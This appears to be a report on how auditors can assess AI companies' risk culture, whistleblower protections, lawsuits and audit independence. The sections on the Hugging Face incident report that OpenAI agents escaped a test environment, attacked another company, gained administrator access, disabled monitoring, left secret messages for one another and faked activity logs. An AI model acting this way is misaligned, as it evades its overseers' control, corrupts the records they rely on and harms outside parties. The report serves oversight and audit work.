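Employees often know about a skipped test or a broken safeguard long before anyone outside the company does. An auditor will hear about it only if employees feel able to speak, and the EU's Code of Practice offers some ways to check whether they do.

### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the Code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission, commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what one looks like. A company that does not meet one of these examples has not necessarily broken the Code. The measure gives no numbers or methods for assessing them, but an auditor could measure all seven.

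| Sign in the Code | What an auditor could measure |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | Share of randomly chosen staff who can say what would stop a launch |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Written objections before recent launches, and how many got a reasoned answer |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus terms of the people who test models, and who decides their promotions |
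| In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Answers by team, with the response rate |
| Staff use internal channels and the company acts on reports | Reports per 100 staff, days until a decision, and share that led to a change |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Date of the last notice, and how long a new employee takes to find the policy |
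| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Pay, reviews and departures of people who reported, compared with similar colleagues |

The Future of Life Institute suggests a pass mark for the survey of 70% of staff agreeing that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". As a rough comparison, an Irish Banking Culture Board survey found that 69% of bank staff who had had a concern felt comfortable raising it, up 10 points since 2018. Almost half of all staff at the board's member banks answered that survey.

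These two percentages describe different groups of people. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees had a safety concern last year and 80 of them were afraid to raise it. If everyone else says they could speak freely, 92% of staff agree with the institute's statement and the company passes easily, even though 40% of those with a concern were afraid to raise it. An auditor should therefore ask employees whether they had a concern before asking how they felt about raising it. *Element 3*, the Australian Department of Finance's guide to risk culture in government, also suggests asking how quickly people raise issues. Speed matters in a rushed release because a concern raised a week after launch comes too late to delay it.

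The number of reports is ambiguous by itself, since a company with few reports may have few problems or many employees who are afraid to report them. If 200 employees say in a staff survey that they had a concern, but the company's log contains only four, either staff are afraid to speak up or they raise concerns elsewhere, such as in a chat channel or a team meeting. An auditor can search the chat messages to find out which.

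### What California's law protects

SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. A large developer must also have an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns and give the person who reports one monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has adopted similar provisions. Before these laws, AI employees had to rely on "patchy state laws" or try to present a safety concern as a matter for the federal securities regulator, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

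The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of a "covered" employee. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests whether models can help people make biological weapons clearly qualifies. A product engineer who sees the test results may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that are legal.

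The split between binding and voluntary documents also creates a problem for whistleblowers. An employee who reports that Anthropic has broken its Frontier Compliance Framework is reporting a violation of the Act. An employee who reports a breach of the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy may not be reporting a violation, and may depend on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate.

An auditor can check the monthly updates, because the company should be able to produce a dated message for every month that each investigation was open.

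### Scores for whistleblowing policies

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy. It took most of the features from international standards and added some specific to AI, such as protection for reporting a breach of a safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

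| Feature | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting that lets investigators write back | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about top executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Written acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Exemption for safety reports from non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Regular measurement of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

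The order of the top three is not meaningful. The overall figures appear to be averages of five group scores, so an item in a small group counts for more than one in a large group. A plain average of all 29 items gives about 5.9 for Google and Anthropic and 5.8 for OpenAI. The individual items are more useful, because they show that each company lacks something a rival has. For example, Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, has no separate channel for employees who suspect the chief executive of wrongdoing.

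A zero can also mean that the institute found no information. OpenAI, for instance, accepts anonymous reports, so its zero in the first row concerns whether investigators can reply to them. An auditor could check this by sending a test report. Google publishes no dedicated policy, and its score depends partly on what it told the institute in a survey. The last row is the most worrying because all nine companies scored zero for checking whether their systems work.

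OpenAI's revised policy, published in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may go to agencies such as the California Attorney General's office, but it still forbids revealing trade secrets outside such protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of violations, and some reports may reach the board's audit committee. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised an earlier arrangement because the legal team that received complaints would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI's description suggests that this conflict remains.

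Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is narrower than its score suggests. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a channel for AI risks, with an option to report anonymously. All reports, including any about the Chief AI Officer, would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

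OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. But in September 2025 Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, which includes such protections. When AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

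### A decent policy and a gagged author

The Future of Life Institute has a separate indicator on reporting culture, which lists cases of how companies treat people who speak up. The indicator has no score of its own.

Meta shows why a company's written policy needs to be assessed separately from its conduct. Its whistleblowing policy scored full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids. But Meta also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she broke a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her case is about a book on Facebook, not a safety test, and she worked there before the current AI race. Still, current staff can see how much a former colleague may have to pay for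 criticising the company, and Meta's policy scored zero on whether it exempts safety reports from non-disparagement agreements.

Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing alleged discrimination by the executive. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that the company dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes this. A British judge rejected a Google sales employee's claim that the company had punished her for reporting a manager. To judge whether a company retaliated, an auditor needs records from before the dispute, such as performance reviews and documents showing when someone first proposed the dismissal.

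The institute treats a low number of leaks as a good sign because staff who trust the company will raise problems internally, but fear would also keep leaks low. According to press reports that AIWI collected, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaks with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had access to the information. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but OpenAI's security team also helps handle employees' reports, and staff may not trust it to keep that work separate from its search for leakers.

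### What insiders have said

Worries among AI staff were already public in March 2024, when *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government. The consultancy Gladstone AI had interviewed people at leading companies for the report, and one of its authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". However, a strong impression from interviews does not show what share of staff were worried, or about which practices.

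AIWI began by consulting more than 100 governance researchers and insiders, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, and every insider it surveyed wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Many of the current and former staff it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected subtle consequences for using it rather than open punishment. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably less trusting than their colleagues, but an auditor could easily survey a random sample of staff to check whether they know how to report a problem.

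The group has since started an anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers people's concerns, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people would use. AIWI screens respondents with questions that only an insider could easily answer. It plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

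The survey's design will limit what those results can show. Respondents are self-selected, every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI has said it will not compare companies. Its promise of anonymity is also slightly unclear. AIWI says on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The metadata may only be answer times, but a nervous employee would notice the inconsistency. An auditor working inside a company could do better by inviting a random sample of employees and reporting how many refused.

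AIWI's collection of 22 past cases is more informative. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous people who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. AIWI chose the 22 from more than 70 and did not contact the companies, so the totals are not a sound basis for ranking companies. A company may appear often because it behaves badly, has more staff, or gets more press coverage.

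AIWI reports that all six named cases led to some change or scrutiny at the company. Nearly any case famous enough to include would have had such an effect, so a potential whistleblower can learn little from these cases about the odds that speaking out will have one. AIWI also says in its newsletter that the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but its case list shows this for only four of the six.

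The details of the anonymous cases are more useful than the counts because an auditor can check them. Insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. An auditor could confirm or refute that in a day using test logs. Another allegation is that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025, which an auditor could confirm or refute using payroll records. Once the auditor has the records, the source's identity and motives hardly matter.

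### What older whistleblower cases suggest

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded 58 details about each, mostly from interviews and news reports. They gave a range when the sources were unclear.

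| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| First report made inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last known report made outside it | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |

The two rows on motive overlap, so anger is a poor reason to dismiss a source. Someone a company has treated badly may exaggerate, but they may also be the only person with nothing left to lose by talking.

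Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem internally. If AI staff behave similarly, many public allegations will have been raised inside the company first. When the press reports a problem, an auditor can look for an earlier internal report of it and check how the company responded. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, so a record of reports that led to visible changes might encourage more people to speak up.

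Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose disclosures succeeded and became well known, and leaves out everyone who stayed silent. This probably explains why so few sought anonymity, since an unnamed source seldom becomes famous. In AIWI's collection, 16 of 22 cases (73%) are anonymous. AIWI sees a recent shift towards anonymity, but the collection methods differ too much for the figures to confirm one. Beri and Baker's retaliation figure also describes famous whistleblowers, so it should not be quoted as the chance that an engineer who emails the compliance team will face retaliation.

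### Why silence is weak evidence

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. AIWI also cites an online post claiming that more than 500 former employees were bound by these agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

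Counting public critics is a poor way to compare companies unless the auditor also knows what departing employees signed. Suppose 100 people leave each of two companies. At the first, 20 leave with serious safety concerns, but agreements and equity keep all but one of them quiet. At the second, five leave with such concerns and one speaks publicly. Each company has one public critic, although four times as many people left the first with serious concerns.

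Employees can have financial reasons to stay quiet even when no agreement requires it. Those who hold shares lose money if their warning lowers the company's value, and many will want to work for another developer in the same small industry. Most insider criticism therefore understates private concern, though individual critics can still be wrong.

### How to read a resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade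 at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

That is good evidence that people inside Anthropic feel the pressure described in race models, since Hubinger and Marks still had jobs to lose, but it is not evidence of a missed commitment. In the press accounts, Coxon objects to racing to superintelligence at all, and a company could keep every promise in its framework and still deserve that criticism. The companies' executives answer that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong.

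The episode also counts in Anthropic's favour, because two senior employees felt able to agree with a critic publicly under their own names. But they are well known and hard to replace, so an auditor would want to know whether a junior tester would dare to do the same. In July, more than 1,200 AI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for government help in building the means to slow development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is weaker evidence of openness, because senior executives signed too and agreeing with them took little courage.

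Several departures close together can happen by chance, even though they look more serious than one, so an auditor needs to know how many people normally leave. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. If a company loses 10% of its staff a year, a safety team of 40 would normally lose about four people. Six or more would leave by chance in roughly one year out of five, but ten or more only about once in 200 years. These estimates assume that people decide independently. Friends often leave together to start a company, so even ten departures would justify further questions but wouldn't establish that something was wrong.

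What the person gave up also matters. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was costly, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still have been mistaken. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon left. Giving up unvested shares just before such a sale is stronger evidence of sincerity than leaving rich a year later. After a sale, many safety staff may leave simply because they can afford to.

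A resignation is most useful as evidence when the person names a decision, its date and who was present. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but a tester who left quietly and remembers which evaluation the company cut short could tell an auditor more. To reach such people, the auditor should ask for a list of everyone who left the safety teams in the past two years, choose whom to interview, and get the company to release them in writing from any agreement that would stop them from answering.

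## What investigations and lawsuits bring out after an incident

A former employee can turn down an auditor's request for an interview, but will find it much harder to refuse a state attorney general, who can serve a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can also demand the other's internal messages and question witnesses under oath.

Suppose an engineer noticed, two days before a launch, that the tests had run on an old version of the model. In a voluntary audit, the company could leave out the chat in which the engineer raised this, and a manager could claim not to remember it. In a lawsuit, a lawyer could demand every message about the tests, show the manager his own reply and ask why he went ahead with the launch.

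A company that expects a lawsuit also has to keep its records. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material and warned that a court could punish it for losing any of it. The list covers material on earlier intrusions, the rules for keeping tests safe, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. An auditor could reuse the list almost unchanged as a document request. The letter is less useful as evidence, because the attorneys general took most of their facts from press reports.

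A subpoena can also protect the person who answers it. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact for the evaluators METR and Redwood Research during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" and broken its policies. Even if OpenAI is right, its other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything that a manager has not cleared. A company would find it much harder to punish employees for answering a subpoena, because the law requires them to answer.

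### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, already had a binding agreement with OpenAI when he announced a formal investigation of the company in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report that Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. An auditor should add these commitments to the list of OpenAI's promises and ask what the committee wrote about the models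 in the July test.

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Around the same time, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

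The subpoena seems to have produced little. Bonta says OpenAI gave his office public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. A company can object to a subpoena, for example to protect its lawyers' advice, and a judge may then have to settle the dispute. Legal powers are stronger than an auditor's, but they can take months to work.

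### What California alleges and what OpenAI admits

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither specific to AI. One lets officials act against a public nuisance. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, so Bonta can use it to hold OpenAI to its public statements, including some that appear in no safety framework. For example, a company that says its test environment can contain its models has made a factual claim that someone can check.

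| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | The environment was "flawed and exploitable" | Its agents escaped through a software flaw |
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and later found that some agents could disable monitoring |
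| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed some of them during testing | It has since strengthened safeguards on its research systems |

No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Bonta makes them "on information and belief", which means the state believes them to be true but does not claim direct knowledge.

"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures. OpenAI's monitoring was weak if nobody there saw the signs, but if somebody saw them and carried on testing, that person made a choice, and an auditor would want to know who it was and what deadline they were working to. Which failure occurred also matters for Bonta's broadest claim, that the attack was the predictable result of "an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. Because any accident can look predictable afterwards, dated warnings, with proof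 of who read them, would be much better evidence about OpenAI's culture than the attack itself.

OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards, but testers often have to switch off a model's filters to find out what it can do, because a filtered model may look harmless when it isn't. With the filters off, the test environment and the monitoring have to provide all the protection, so an auditor would ask whether OpenAI had checked both beforehand.

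According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure included in the complaint. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases from the complaint. In one, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

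The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as losing control. It also can't be compared with the far larger number of times that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access, since a model can have access and do nothing with it. To compare companies, an auditor would need to apply one definition to all of them.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) includes OpenAI's fullest reply. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It added that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. It is a good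 reason not to conclude from the lawsuit that OpenAI is less careful than its rivals, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

According to Mission Local, an outside investigation by METR found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Test logs would settle many of the disputes about releases, but only if the models under test can't alter them, so an auditor should ask where the company keeps its logs and which agents have permission to write to them.

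### Why SB 53 missed the incident

California's AI safety law, SB 53, apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. The faked logs might support an argument under that second rule.

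An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had filed the incident reports required by SB 53 could therefore have found nothing wrong. If none of the 80 losses of control met the reporting threshold, a regulator relying on those reports would have counted none of them. Nuclear regulators count even unplanned shutdowns that hurt nobody, but SB 53's reporting rule leaves out much of the equivalent information about AI. Complying with the rule is therefore poor evidence that a company's testing is safe.

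Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the definition requires both, it would exclude an attack that only knocked a website offline. OpenAI's own notices to outside organisations already went further than this proposal, covering cases in which its models "may have impaired the availability of an online service".

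State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Newsom's November 2026 recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until the law changes, an auditor should ask for a company's full list of incidents, including those it had no duty to report.

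### Launch decisions in the chatbot lawsuits

At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users (Boone, 2026: *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Families have also brought wrongful-death suits. These cases are mostly about what the chatbot said to people, but some filings also describe how OpenAI decided to launch a model.

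Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Its Attorney General blames the harm on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the state's account of the 2024 GPT-4o launch. Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model for one week, that safety staff demanded more time to look for ways it could fail or harm users, and that "Altman personally overruled them." It also alleges that the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted that testing had been "squeezed".

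The claim about Altman is the more serious one because it describes him personally rejecting a request for more testing time. If it is true, the hurried testing was a decision rather than gradual drift. But Florida's version may not be independent evidence. The Washington Post had reported the one-week test in 2024, and the parents in the wrongful-death case Raine v. OpenAI made much the same allegation about Altman in August 2025. Lawyers often draw on earlier articles and complaints, so all three documents could rest on one source. An auditor should count them as one piece of evidence until somebody produces the request and Altman's answer.

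OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o. In reply to Florida, it said that it keeps updating ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). That reply is about how ChatGPT behaves now and doesn't address who approved the 2024 launch or on what evidence. Florida's lawyers can demand the original test schedule and the messages from launch week, but they filed their suit two years after the model's release.

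### Using a pending lawsuit in a compliance record

Lawsuits tend to follow failures that somebody noticed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. If its staff had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have learned of it much later, and there might have been no lawsuit. A rival with the same weaknesses but less observant victims would have a cleaner legal record. An auditor should therefore not treat the absence of lawsuits as a sign of good conduct.

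A state's decision to sue adds little to what the incident already showed. Suppose that, after an incident this public, an attorney general would sue a reliable developer 60% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time. An auditor who gave the developer a 50% chance of being reliable should lower that to 43% on hearing of the suit. Documents disclosed during the case could move the estimate much further in either direction.

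Those documents need careful reading because each side publishes the ones that help it. A state's lawyers might quote an engineer who wrote "we're not ready" and leave out a message from two days later saying the team had fixed the problem. The company's lawyers might quote only the later message. An auditor with access to the company should read the whole exchange.

The compliance record should list each factual claim separately, with its date, its source and whether it is an allegation, an admission or a finding. Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its own internal policies would be recorded as "too little evidence to tell" until someone identifies the policy and shows the breach. OpenAI's admission that it learned of the attack from the victim already counts as evidence, regardless of how the case ends.

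The outcome of a case can mislead, too. A judge might decide that nuisance law does not apply to AI testing and dismiss that part of California's case without considering whether the testing was safe. A company might settle without admitting anything. The auditor should then record any promises in the settlement as new commitments and treat the original allegations as unresolved. The size of a fine does not show how serious the conduct was. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more.

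Legal pressure can also reduce the evidence available later. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe. That is reasonable after an escape, but a company that stopped permanently would no longer know how dangerous its models were. OpenAI's count of 80 incidents is now in a complaint against it, whereas a company that kept no count would have had none to hand over. An auditor should give OpenAI some credit for having the count and ask its rivals for theirs.

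## Whether auditors report what they find

An auditor who finds a damaging record, such as a list of 80 occasions when a company lost control of its models, has to decide whether to put it in the report. In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. Researchers have measured how much this arrangement distorts audits, though they studied polluting plants and factories that supply global brands, not AI developers.

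### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An audit firm visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Plants choose and pay their auditors. The court that set up the system added some safeguards: audit teams need technical qualifications and must recertify every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can disqualify an auditor who files false reports.

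Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

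- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

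The other plants kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for airborne particles. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, and the colleges found 59% above it.

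Results clustered just under a limit can be a sign of misreporting, but they can also be accurate, since a plant that wants to save money will clean up just enough to pass. The researchers could rule out this innocent explanation only because they had the second set of measurements. xAI's dishonesty scores of 47% and 49% are similarly close to its limit of 50%, and an auditor would need to repeat the tests to check whether they are accurate.

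Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the whole improvement. A client who checked a firm's references would have learned little about how honest its next report would be, because the firm's honesty depended on who paid it and who might check its work.

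### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the readings vary). Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated gap fell to 0.11.

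The reduction was mostly in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when pollution was over the limit by less than one and a half times. Plants apparently cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to severe punishment.

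The reforms came as a package, so the Gujarat experiment cannot show which part made auditors report more accurately, or prove that central payment works on its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would achieve much alone. An auditor could accept higher pay and report as before. If auditors were back-checked but not assigned to plants, one who hoped to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. There is weaker evidence for two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose sharply when the bonus began. At plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked also reported more accurately. The same was not true at plants under the new rules, where back-checks had been going on for nearly two years.

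Auditors under the usual system already faced a limit on repeat audits and the threat of being struck off, but they still filed false reports. Neither safeguard was enough while hardly anybody checked their figures.

### Factory audits for global brands

Many multinational companies require suppliers to meet a code of conduct on working conditions and rely on private auditors to inspect the factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, carried out by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when the team included somebody who had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or less training in audit skills, and when everyone on it was male.

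Nobody re-inspected these factories, so a short list of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be more confident of passing, and a factory may have fixed the violations found on the first visit before the second. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and to see things as the managers do. Both explanations are plausible. The Gujarat experiment makes the result on payment easier to believe because its researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements.

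The finding on training suggests that a doctorate in machine learning may not prepare someone to audit an AI company. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), which draws policy lessons from the research, reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found significantly more violations, while those with higher educational credentials did not. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that experience teaches auditors tricks, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit. At an AI company, the equivalent might be noticing that a test log contains no failed runs, or that six executives signed off on a launch within the same four minutes.

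In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. One disaster does not show how often certificates are wrong. The exits may have been unlocked during the audit, although barred windows would have been harder to hide. When AI auditors arrive on an agreed date, a developer can similarly prepare its interviews and demonstrations. Old messages and test logs are less vulnerable to such preparation, provided that nobody can edit them.

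### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from the first three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

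The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, appeared in September's reports as signing for xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
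| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for bringing in technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

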